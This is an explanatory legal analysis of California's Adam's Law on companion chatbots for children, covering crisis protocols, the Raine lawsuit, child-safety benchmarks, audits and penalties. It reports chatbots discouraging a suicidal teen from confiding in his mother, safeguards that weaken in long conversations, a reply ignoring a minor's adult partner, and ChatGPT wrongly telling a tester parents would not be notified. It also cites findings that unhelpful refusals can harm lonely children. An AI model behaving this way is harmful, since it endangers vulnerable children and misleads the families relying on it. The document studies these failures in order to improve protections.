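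If Rosa says she needs running shoes for the track team, the operator can show her a labeled shoe advertisement during that session. It should not use the remark to choose advertisements the next day, since the exception covers only information from the current session. If she says she hates her body, the operator cannot use the remark to advertise diet products, because she has expressed a feeling, not an interest in buying something. The distinction could be harder to draw if she asked about ways to lose weight.

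These rules are looser than earlier ones. Until August 17, the list of forbidden chatbot behavior included product advertising during a chat. According to a Senate analysis reproduced by CalMatters, the Assembly's amendments "refine and loosen" the advertising bans.

An operator cannot sell personal information about a child that it gathers through the chatbot, even with a parent's consent. It may use or share this information only where necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, protect safety and security, or meet legal obligations, unless another part of the chapter allows more. These limits do not cover data that the same company collects elsewhere, such as on a social network, although other privacy laws may.

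Section 21813 also prohibits dark patterns in the required features and controls. An operator could not, for example, give parents a large button for turning memory on and hide the option to turn it off three menus deep.

### Interface tests and incident reports

The controls must be easy for children and parents to find, understand and use. By January 1, 2028, and every two years after that, the operator must test them with representative samples of both groups and document its design decisions. The law sets no pass mark and does not require the operator to publish the results.

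Each operator must also provide a public channel through which outsiders, such as teachers or doctors, can report child safety incidents to the company. The August 17 version would have let people using the channel see summaries of other substantiated reports, and would have made operators publish the number of reports they send each year to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Legislators removed both requirements on August 28, so a teacher who reports a problem may have no way to learn whether others have reported it too. The law sets no deadline for the operator to respond.

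## What must happen when a child is at risk of suicide

From July 1, 2027, section 21812(d)(1) requires every operator that admits children to have a documented crisis response protocol. The protocol must cover what the chatbot tells a child about suicide and what the operator does when a child seems to be in danger. Section 21812.5 adds duties after serious self-harm or a death.

### Harmful answers and referrals

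The protocol must "mitigate any material risk" that the chatbot will generate a statement promoting suicide or self-harm to a child. As with SB 243's protocol, one harmful answer does not by itself prove a violation. The June version of the bill covered "any risk", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. With "material" added, operators can disregard remote risks.

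The law does not define "promotes". The word clearly covers a chatbot that urges a child to self-harm. It is less clear whether it also covers one that agrees with a child that life is hopeless, or one that gives a factual answer to a dangerous question.

The protocol must also provide "timely in-service support" with a clear referral to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. A help page elsewhere on the company's website would probably not be enough. The June version required a referral when the operator determined that a child had expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the final version dropped that condition without replacing it. In practice, SB 243 supplies a trigger, because its protocol for all users already requires a referral when a user expresses such thoughts.

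### A credible and imminent threat

A stronger duty begins when "the operator determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The operator must then do at least one of two things:

- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable
- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent crisis line

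Eichen and Leong also read these as alternatives. An operator may do both, but it could put a 988 call button in the chat and never alert a parent, even one who has linked an account.

A call button is more useful than a referral because the child does not have to look up and dial a number, but the child still has to press the button. The law does not require the operator to contact emergency services, have an employee read the conversation or stop the chat.

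SB 1119 does not define "credible" or "imminent" either. A child who plans to act tonight is in imminent danger, but one who names a date two months away probably is not, even though that child could act sooner.

The word "determines" is harder to apply. Companies usually detect self-harm with software that scores each message for risk, and it is unclear whether a high score counts as a determination or whether a person must review it first. The duty also does not apply merely because the operator should have recognized the danger, so a company with poor detection might owe a child less than one with good detection. A prosecutor could argue that poor detection makes the whole protocol inadequate.

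### When a parent is the danger

An operator must not rely on notifying a parent if doing so would "risk a threat of serious harm to the child". It must still take one of the two steps, so it should then offer the direct connection to a crisis line. It should do the same when no parent has linked an account.

The law does not specify how an operator would learn that a parent is dangerous, how likely the harm must be, or whether emotional harm counts. Often the only evidence will be what the child has told the chatbot. Some children will describe real abuse, while others may exaggerate to stop an alert they need.

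An operator that notifies a parent must tell the child it is doing so. The law does not specify whether the child should be told first. Advance notice would give the child a chance to say if the parent is violent, but it might frighten the child into ending the conversation. Separately, the operator must tell children with linked accounts that a parent may receive an alert if the chatbot detects a risk to their safety.

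### After serious self-harm or a death

Section 21812.5 applies when an operator has given notice under the rule on imminent threats, or when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" the child's conversations with the chatbot. The operator must then notify a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so. It must also keep, for at least three years and in a usable and exportable form, any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm.

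This creates an odd difference between past and future harm. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that they seriously injured themselves last night, the operator must notify a parent if practicable, even if the parent hasn't linked an account. But the operator can meet its duty by showing a 988 button if the same child says they plan to do it tonight.

The section leaves several other questions open:

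- **Dangerous parents.** Section 21812.5 does not repeat the exception for a parent who might harm the child. Read literally, it could require an operator to tell an abusive father about his daughter's self-harm. A court might stretch "if practicable" to avoid this result, but the word normally concerns whether something is feasible, not whether it is safe.
- **The phrase "based on".** It could describe how the operator knows about the harm, or it could mean that the conversations led to the harm. Under the second reading, an operator that denies its chatbot played any part could argue that it owes nothing.
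- **Records after a 988 connection.** Offering a crisis line is not obviously "notice". An operator that chooses this option may have no duty under this section to keep the conversation unless it learns of serious self-harm or a death.

The operator cannot delete the child's account while it is associated with a preserved record. The text printed by CalMatters has no exception for a child or parent who asks for deletion. The operator could presumably suspend the account, since a suspended account still exists.

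The section gives parents no new right to read the saved conversations. They can still request their child's personal information under the California Consumer Privacy Act, as far as that law allows.

### The pattern alleged in the Raine case

In their *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents allege that he repeatedly told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts between December 2024 and his death in April 2025. OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. According to the complaint, flagged messages rose from two or three a week to more than 20, and OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

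He could not have had a linked parent account, because OpenAI introduced parental controls only in September 2025. The table assumes that the allegations are true and that Adam's Law had been in force.

| Alleged event | What the law would have required | What it would not have required |
|---|---|---|
| He first mentions suicidal thoughts | A referral to a crisis service | Telling his parents |
| Flagged messages become much more frequent | Nothing specific to the increase | A human review or a pause in the conversation |
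| He announces an attempt that night | A direct connection to a crisis line, once the operator determines that the threat is credible and imminent | Telling his parents before the attempt |
| He reports earlier attempts | Notice to a parent if practicable, and preservation of the conversations | Notice if the operator had no practicable way to reach a parent |
| The chatbot discourages him from confiding in his mother | Reasonable measures to prevent such answers | A guarantee that they never occur |
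| He sends a final image, which the software scores at 0% for self-harm risk | Nothing new, if the operator makes no determination from the image or the messages around it | Action on a danger that the operator did not recognize |

The law would probably have made the most difference after he reported an attempt. OpenAI would then have had to notify his parents if practicable, though it is unclear whether the company had any way to contact them.

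The referral duty might have changed little in Adam's case. OpenAI said in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had shown significant risk factors for years before using ChatGPT. The complaint acknowledges that the chatbot sometimes gave crisis resources, but alleges that it then continued the harmful conversation.

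Adam's Law has no rule for repeated disclosures. Its ban on persistent conversational memory makes an exception for information needed to ensure a child's safety, so an operator may connect a warning on Friday with one on Monday, but does not have to. Another 2026 bill, described in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *AB 1988* (2026), is firmer. Its April 14 version would require operators to pause a conversation and direct the user to 988 after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services sponsored the bill.

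### How well chatbots recognize a crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. The company also acknowledged that its tools failed to direct people to professional help 9% of the time.

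The most detailed recent test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which supported Adam's Law. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that it also receives money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates.

The institute compared ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then ran the same prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

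| Share of responses to prompts that called for a crisis resource | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline, all conditions | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any professional or medical resource, all conditions | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult, all conditions | 87% | 94% |
| Named a crisis hotline, suicide and self-harm only | 88% | 77% |
| Gave any professional or medical resource, suicide and self-harm only | 88% | 88% |

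The suicide and self-harm rows matter most for the law. After the launch, nearly a quarter of the responses in those rows did not name a hotline. Some pointed to a doctor or other medical help, which might not count as a referral to a "crisis service".

The test cannot show that the teen mode caused the decline, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The institute also did not measure how often its testers agreed when scoring responses. Its clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound.

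They were more worried about the drop in questions. Before the launch, almost every response to a crisis prompt contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe. Afterwards, only 13% did. An operator that doesn't ask will find it harder to determine whether a threat is imminent.

ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists decided that none of them called for one. A mistaken alert to a parent is more serious than an unnecessary hotline number, which does little harm by itself, although teenagers who see it constantly may stop reading it.

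False alarms are hard to avoid because few users are in crisis in any given week. Suppose a company monitors one million teenagers, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are planning suicide, and its detector flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would produce 1,350 correct alerts and 9,985 false ones, so only about 12% of alerts would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 57%. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers users of all ages, but a real detector would face the same difficulty.

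### Long conversations

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation continues. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teen accounts for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025). It found that the chatbots often handled brief exchanges well, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer ones.

OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 post, quoted in the Raine complaint, that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violated its safeguards. According to OpenAI test results cited in the complaint, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single prompts but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length might not explain the whole drop.

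These results are from 2025, and companies have since replaced the models. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes new tests that simulate extended mental health conversations. The law's default limit of one hour per session should help somewhat, but a child can send many messages in an hour.

### OpenAI's alerts to parents

OpenAI already alerts parents with linked accounts in what its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) calls "limited high-risk situations". The company added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026.

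The Youth AI Safety Institute tried to find out what triggers an alert. Its testers created more than a dozen accounts, listed the users as teenagers and linked each account to a parent account. They posed as four fictional teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert even though every conversation included explicit disclosures.

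Alerts did arrive during the institute's longer tests, which ran for weeks. Before the teen mode launched, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account and received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account and received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on that subject. Neither of these gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more alerts as the disclosures continued.

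The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than the severity of a single message. Its evidence is suggestive but limited. OpenAI said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts had not been linked that long. The institute said that others had, and stood by its findings. But the new accounts were also free, while the account that received the later alerts was paid, so conversation history was not the only difference between them.

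Press reports emphasized two alerts in 450 prompts, which is not a detection rate because the psychiatrists thought only 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource, and one alert can reasonably cover a series of messages.

OpenAI told Tech Times UK that it had committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once accounts are linked (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). It said the initial delay was due to identity checks that prevent it from linking a teenager to the wrong adult. A wrong link would be dangerous because a stranger could learn from an alert that a child is vulnerable.

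Under Adam's Law, a missed alert would not necessarily be a violation, because OpenAI could offer a direct connection to 988 instead. The institute counted whether ChatGPT named a hotline, but not whether a teenager could reach one with a single tap. ChatGPT also told a tester that it would not contact parents, although the account had parent notifications turned on. That conflicts with the new rules, which from July 2027 require the operator to tell such a child that a parent may be notified.

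### Whether to tell parents

A parent can stay with a suicidal child, make the home safer and arrange treatment, while a crisis line can do much less unless the child contacts it and keeps talking. Faster alerts also seem possible, since an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes when the institute tested AI mental health apps designed for teenagers.

For some children, though, home is part of the danger. In one test, the institute's testers posed as a 14-year-old girl living with an abusive father and warned ChatGPT that contacting him would put her life at risk. An automated system would have to determine whether such a warning was true.

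Gay or transgender children may fear that an alert will reveal their sexuality or gender identity to their parents. An alert does not have to include this information. OpenAI limits what it shares, and the alerts that the institute received named only the type of risk. But Adam's Law does not limit what an alert may contain, and even a brief one could lead a parent to search the child's phone. If the child might face violence or lose their home as a result, the exception for serious harm should apply, provided the operator knows about the danger.

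Children may also stop confiding in a chatbot, or move to another, if they know it might alert a parent. That would be bad for them if the chatbot was directing them to help, but good if it was making them worse.

Clinicians face a similar choice. Therapists generally keep what teenagers tell them confidential, but explain at the start that they will involve a parent if there is a serious risk of suicide. They usually tell the teenager first and share only what the parent needs to keep the child safe. If they suspect abuse, they contact child protection authorities. It is unclear whether any professional body has issued guidance on alerts sent by chatbots.

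Like this practice, Adam's Law reserves its stronger duty for serious danger and requires notice to the child. But a therapist can question the child, assess the home and look for another trusted adult, and the law does not require anyone at the company to do these things. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert quoted in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*, said AI lacks the "nuanced understanding" needed to recognize distress and respond well. Rowe also warned that having people monitor conversations would raise privacy concerns.

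Most children may never have parent alerts set up before a crisis. Parental controls do not help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*. On ChatGPT, teenagers also choose whether to link their account to a parent's, and they can unlink it at any time. Those who fear their parents are probably the least likely to link accounts, which protects some of them from an alert that could put them in danger but leaves them with only the crisis line.

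## Risk assessments before release and independent audits

Section 21812(a) requires an operator that admits children to assess the risks to them, and take steps to reduce those risks, before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. Under section 21814, an outside auditor later checks whether the operator has complied with the whole law.

Marigold, a hypothetical company, has offered a companion chatbot to teenagers and adults since 2025 and earns $900 million a year. In October 2027 it plans to give the chatbot a newer language model and a warmer tone.

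### Deciding whether the update counts

The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, defines a substantial modification as a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". Marigold's new model almost certainly qualifies, but correcting a typo in the settings menu would not. Brinsa (2026) suggested in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* that a memory upgrade or a warmer tone could also require a new assessment.

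The law does not address gradual change. If Marigold made ten small adjustments over a year, none of them material, its chatbot could become much warmer without any assessment. A careful operator would compare each release with the last version it assessed rather than with the previous release.

The enacted law requires risk assessments before releases rather than on a fixed schedule, so Marigold might need four in one year and none in the next. If it stopped changing its chatbot before July 1, 2027, it would not have to do any, even if evidence later emerged that the chatbot was harming children.

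### Writing the assessment and acting on it

The risk assessment must contain:

- a summary of the results of any evaluation of each covered harm
- a high-level description of the operator's methods
- citations to the public benchmarks and research it consulted
- a description of any other evaluations or, if it relied only on public benchmarks, a justification for running no others
- a description of any child safety organization, expert or researcher it consulted in developing new methods

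Marigold has to assess all four kinds of covered harm. It might test whether the chatbot encourages dangerous diets or pressures children to spend money, how it treats a lonely 14-year-old, whether it asks for a home address, and whether its answers get worse when a child mentions a disability or religion.

The words "any evaluation" make it somewhat unclear whether an operator must test for every harm or only report the tests it chose to run. The law calls for a "comprehensive" assessment, so skipping a whole category of harm would be risky. Consulting outside experts seems to be optional.

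According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version of the bill required operators to assess how risks differed by age and to consider data from actual use. The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that a new chatbot has no such data. The final text dropped both requirements for all chatbots, including those that children have used for years.

Suppose Marigold simulates 400 conversations between a lonely 14-year-old and each version of its chatbot. The old version encourages emotional reliance in 16 of them (4%) and the new one in 36 (9%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Marigold must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risk. It rewrites the new version's standing instructions and repeats the test, and the count falls to 20 (5%).

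SB 1119 sets no maximum failure rate for releasing a chatbot and doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the release. The company has to mitigate only the risks that the assessment identifies, so a company that tests less may have fewer risks to mitigate.

Marigold can write one assessment for a comparable set of chatbots, which should spare it from assessing every character in its app separately.

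The company must also publish a child safety policy on its website and keep it accurate. The policy describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents and responds to covered harms. It also explains how the company handles age assurance, children's data, advertising, default settings, crises and forbidden behavior. The policy does not have to include test results, so parents would not learn about the 36 conversations.

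### When an audit is due

Marigold does not need an audit for its October 2027 release. Its first audit is due by January 1, 2029, and it must have another every two years after that. A company that launches its first companion chatbot later needs an audit before launch, when the auditor can examine plans and tests but not how the chatbot behaves with real children.

After the first audit, an operator must also get one before releasing any substantial modification "for which the applicable risk assessment shows an increased child safety risk". If Marigold made the same update in 2030, it would have to decide for itself whether its results showed an increase, and it would have an incentive to find none, because an audit could delay the release. The jump from 16 failures to 36 would probably count as an increase, but the difference between 16 and the final count of 20 could easily be due to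 chance. The law does not specify whether to compare the versions before or after mitigation, or how large an increase must be.

Operators with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Revenue from any source counts toward that threshold, so a large retailer with a little-used companion app would need an audit, while a startup with millions of teenage users might not.

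### Which rules bind the auditor

The chapter has two versions of section 21814, and the second applies because AB 1405, the bill on AI auditors, became law. The second version omits the first's rules on auditors and relies on AB 1405 instead.

| Subject | Version that does not apply | Version that applies, with AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the results | The auditor may have no financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence |
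| Auditing its own work | No specific rule | The auditor cannot evaluate a system it materially designed, developed or operated for the operator |
| Former employees | No specific rule | The auditor cannot assign anyone who held material responsibility for the audited subject at the operator in the past 12 months |
| Certification | The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury | The auditor signs a statement, without an oath, that the audit followed AB 1405 |

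AB 1405 has more detailed rules on auditor independence than the other version, but weaker rules on certification. Under the other version, an auditor that knowingly certified false results could have faced criminal prosecution. The signed statement under AB 1405 is unsworn and covers how the auditor did the work, not whether the results are true. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General. The official digest printed with Adam's Law still mentions a signature under penalty of perjury, which could mislead readers.

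Licensed accountants satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

AB 1405's independence rules apply to "registered" auditors, but the state has until January 1, 2029 to open the registry, and auditors do not have to register until that day. The first child safety audits are due by the same date, so an unregistered auditor could carry out Marigold's first audit in 2028 without being subject to those detailed rules. Adam's Law still defines an auditor as an "independent third-party", but the version that applies does not define independence.

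### Who sees the results

| Document | Who receives it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The auditor, if it reasonably needs it | The operator does not have to publish it or send it to the state |
| Full audit report | The operator | It must keep an unredacted copy while the chatbot is in use and for five more years |
| Summary of the audit | The Attorney General | Due within 30 business days; a company officer confirms its accuracy, but not under oath |
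| Full report on request | The Attorney General | Only "for cause"; the operator may redact trade secrets and private information |
| High-level summary | The public | The operator posts it on its website within 90 days |

The operator writes both summaries. If Marigold's summary played down a serious finding, the Attorney General might see no cause to request the full report. Cause could also come from other sources, such as the complaint system that the Attorney General must open by 2028. The law does not define "cause".

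A full report sent to the Attorney General is confidential, though the office can use it for enforcement. The confidentiality clause does not mention the operator's own copy, so a family suing Marigold could ask a court to order the company to produce it.

According to the privacy committee, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025, asking them to let outsiders test models before release and publish the findings without company approval. Adam's Law does not require companies to allow either.

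### What child safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of test prompts or simulated conversations with a method for scoring the answers. Marigold can choose from several. Early ones relied on prompts designed to provoke a harmful answer. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) covered ages 7 to 17, and *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models with 1,283 prompts.

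Newer benchmarks test for less obvious dangers. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 prompts to test, among other things, whether a model deepens a child's emotional dependence on it. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) has a simulated teenager talk with a chatbot, then changes one detail, such as how the teenager responds to an offer of help, and compares the results.

Test results support assessing each release. KORA, a project that tests AI for child safety, ran 32 models through scenarios in 25 categories of risk. Herlin reported in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that models failed nearly half of the scenarios on average. Newer models were not always safer, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than its GPT-5.2.

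Scores also depend heavily on whether a model is told that it is talking to a child. KORA's scores rose by 26 points on average when testers gave the models the child's age. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) also reports large gains with simulated children aged 7 to 11. Marigold could therefore get a misleadingly high score by giving the model the child's age in the test but not in the finished product.

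KORA has also tested finished products. In its *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, an AI posing as a child talked to 11 apps, and another AI judged that 47% of the 1,144 conversations failed. The apps' filters, policies and parental controls looked better than the conversations did. Audits under Adam's Law could miss this kind of gap. They examine an operator's "internal controls, processes, and systems", and the auditor must describe the testing done to check that safety measures work but does not have to talk to the chatbot.

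KORA acknowledges that its simulated child may not talk like a real one and that short conversations miss attachments that build over weeks. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that existing research had not evaluated how chatbots respond as a user moves from suicidal thoughts to planning. The law's duty on imminent threats could begin at roughly that point.

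Benchmarks can also reward the wrong answers, because many count a refusal as safe. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) showed 19 therapists, social workers and others who work with vulnerable young people a set of chatbot replies. Some said a refusal could teach a lonely child that asking for help is pointless. They were also alarmed that when a 14-year-old wanted gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, the chatbot suggested gifts and ignored the age difference. A filter that looks for forbidden words would probably have missed this problem.

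The practitioners sometimes disagreed about what a good answer was, which makes it hard to set a pass mark. For example, some wanted chatbots to suggest local services, while others worried about asking children where they live.

Public benchmarks make testing affordable for small companies. KORA's is free, and according to KORA, an app maker called Pebble switched model suppliers partly because of the benchmark's results. But a company can tune its chatbot to a test it has seen. Operators must justify relying only on public benchmarks, which gives them some reason to write their own tests.

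Auditors have no settled standard for judging these results. AB 1405 requires them to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". It also lets the state's Government Operations Agency adopt regulations and additional professional standards for auditors. Common Sense Media's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* announced a project with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to develop standards for testing AI used by young people.

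### What happened with similar audits in Europe

The closest precedent is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. In the first round of audits, in 2024, nearly all of the 19 services received some negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

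DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticized auditors for leaving gaps and for seeming reluctant to interpret the law or properly assess broad risks to society. Some auditors measured compliance against benchmarks the platforms had set themselves. Similar problems could be worse in California. The EU has a detailed regulation on how to conduct these audits, as *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains, but California so far has nothing comparable.

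A company can also replace an auditor it dislikes. The social network X hired BDO after its previous auditor, FTI Consulting, was relatively critical, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). AB 1405 does not prohibit this. Outsiders could see that X had changed auditors because the EU's audit reports are public. In California, the summaries that operators publish and send to the Attorney General do not have to name the auditor.

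Risk assessments that companies write about themselves also have a mixed record. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied three years of these assessments under the DSA and concluded, in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), that in their current form they were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

### Objections about cost and secrecy

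In an April letter about an early version of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce said companies had spent millions of dollars on outside fees for European audits. It also said that few auditors were qualified and that each audit had to begin as soon as the previous one ended. The letter does not break down the costs, and the Chamber represents companies that would have to pay them. The two-year cycle, the exemption for smaller operators and a rule that lets one audit cover comparable chatbots address part of the complaint. The shortage of auditors may remain, since many of the first audits will probably be due at about the same time.

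The Chamber also argued that auditors cannot judge how a product affects children when researchers who have spent their careers on the subject still disagree. The enacted law largely avoids this objection by giving auditors the narrower task of checking whether the operator has the required policies and follows them. But an operator could pass such an audit even if its chatbot harms children.

Operators can make auditors work on company premises, restrict their note-taking and require confidentiality. These restrictions address much of the concern about trade secrets but could also make it harder for auditors to check the evidence thoroughly, although AB 1405 requires registered auditors to report any material gaps in the access they received.

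It is harder to answer the Chamber's warning that employees would write less frankly about risks if their assessments could become evidence in lawsuits. Operators do not have to publish the assessments, but Adam's Law does not prevent a court from ordering operators to hand them over. If a child came to harm after growing dependent on Marigold's chatbot, the family's lawyers would want to see the test with 36 failures, and Marigold would point to the second test, which had 20. Brinsa expects such records to become part of a company's defense, which gives operators a reason to document their tests and repairs carefully.

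## Penalties and lawsuits

Section 21816 lets public prosecutors seek civil penalties for any violation of Adam's Law and lets a harmed child sue for compensation over some violations. Until July 2027, prosecutors can enforce little besides the age assurance rules.

### Lawsuits by public prosecutors

Adam's Law allows lawsuits by the prosecutors who enforce California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad statute against unlawful and deceptive business practices. They include the Attorney General, district attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities.

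For each affected child, a court can order an operator to pay up to $5,000 per negligent violation and up to $15,000 per intentional one. Prosecutors can also recover attorney's fees. The penalties go to the prosecutor's office, or to a state enforcement fund if the Attorney General brought the case.

Among prosecutors, only the Attorney General can use section 21816 to seek an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. If an operator never turned on the time limits for children, a district attorney could seek penalties but could not use this section to make the company turn them on. The district attorney may be able to seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law instead, by arguing that breaking Adam's Law is an unlawful business practice. Adam's Law bars private suits under that statute but not suits by prosecutors, who can use it to seek injunctions and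 further penalties.

The law does not define "negligent" or "intentional". An operator that took reasonable care but broke a rule would probably owe no penalty, though the Attorney General could still seek an injunction. The law gives operators no grace period to fix a violation before a prosecutor sues.

### A penalty involving 10,000 children

Suppose Marigold, the hypothetical chatbot company, releases a faulty update in October 2027. For 30 days, the update switches on push notifications and persistent conversational memory for 10,000 children in California. A court finds Marigold negligent because it should have caught the mistake in testing.

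If the update counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is 10,000 × $5,000, or $50 million. If Marigold had switched the features on deliberately, the maximum would be $150 million. Other ways of counting give very different results:

| Way of counting | Affected children | Violations per child | Maximum if negligent | Maximum if intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update is one violation | 10,000 | 1 | $50 million | $150 million |
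| Each wrong setting is a violation | 10,000 | 2 | $100 million | $300 million |
| Each wrong setting is a new violation every day | 10,000 | 60 | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| The update is one violation, but it affects only the 4,000 children who received a notification | 4,000 | 1 | $20 million | $60 million |

The enacted law does not specify how to count violations. Legislators removed clauses that would have made each missed AI notice and each forbidden response a separate violation, but did not replace them with another rule. The removal gives operators a good argument against counting every message as a violation. Under older consumer protection laws, California courts have decided case by case what counts as one violation.

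A judge would be unlikely to impose a $3 billion penalty on Marigold, which earns $900 million a year. The amounts in the law are maximums, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits what a court can impose. Still, the range of possible penalties gives prosecutors considerable leverage in settlement talks, because a company cannot easily predict what it would owe if it lost.

The formula works less well for duties that do not concern particular children. If Marigold failed to hire an auditor, a prosecutor could argue that the failure affected every child who used the chatbot. Marigold could reply that it affected none of them, so the penalty should be zero.

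### Lawsuits by families

A child can sue only if a violation of section 21812(d)(1) to (5) caused them "actual harm". Those paragraphs cover the crisis response protocol, usage reminders and other safeguards, default settings and parental controls, AI notices, and forbidden chatbot behavior. A parent or guardian can sue on the child's behalf.

The family can recover actual damages, attorney's fees and costs, and can ask for an injunction, which a district attorney cannot get under the same section. The law provides no fixed sum for each violation and, after the August amendments, no punitive damages.

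Two kinds of harm must pass a threshold before a child can sue over them. One is financial harm, which must exceed $1,000 per child. Suppose a chatbot tells children that they must buy virtual gifts to keep its friendship, and 10,000 children spend $40 each. Although they lose $400,000 in total, none of them can sue under Adam's Law for the money, because they cannot combine their losses. A prosecutor could still seek penalties.

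There is no threshold for physical harm, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". The law does not define this phrase, but California courts already use it in negligence cases for distress so severe that an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with it. A judge would probably use the same test, though it is unclear whether the standard would be a reasonable adult or a reasonable child.

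The family must also show that the harm resulted from the violation. This could be very difficult after a suicide, because the operator can point to earlier depression, trouble at school or other causes. If the violation is forbidden chatbot behavior, the family must also show that the operator failed to take reasonable measures.

Adam's Law does not mention lawsuits after a child's death. It lets a parent sue "on behalf of that child", not for the parent's own loss. In a case like Adam Raine's, the parents would have to combine it with older California laws that let an estate pursue a dead person's claims and let close relatives sue for wrongful death.

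### What families cannot sue over

The private right of action does not cover:

- failing to determine users' ages
- skipping or mishandling a risk assessment, or failing to reduce the risks it identifies
- failing to publish an accurate child safety policy
- designing confusing controls or providing no way to report incidents
- failing to notify a parent or keep records after a death or serious self-harm
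- selling or misusing a child's data
- failing to undergo an audit

Prosecutors can pursue all of these. Families also cannot get around the list by suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money sue over violations of many other statutes.

Families cannot sue directly over section 21813, which contains the advertising rules. But the list of forbidden chatbot behavior includes advertising that breaks those rules during a chat, so a family could sue if the operator took no reasonable measures against it and the child suffered enough harm.

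If an operator wrongly classifies a 13-year-old as an adult, the child gets no time limits or parental controls. The family cannot sue over the age check itself, but could argue that the operator let a child use the chatbot without the required default settings. The operator would reply that this is still a claim about the age check. The text supports both arguments, and how courts decide could matter a great deal because misclassified children have the least protection.

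### Other claims against chatbot companies

Section 21817 makes the remedies in Adam's Law "cumulative", so families keep their rights under SB 243 and under ordinary injury law. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it was careful.

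| | Adam's Law | SB 243 | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff must show | Actual harm from a breach of certain duties to children | Injury from a breach of SB 243 | Harm caused by carelessness | Harm caused by a defective product |
| Damages | Actual damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages | Actual damages |
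| Punitive damages | Not provided | Not provided | Possible for malice, oppression or fraud | Possible for malice, oppression or fraud |
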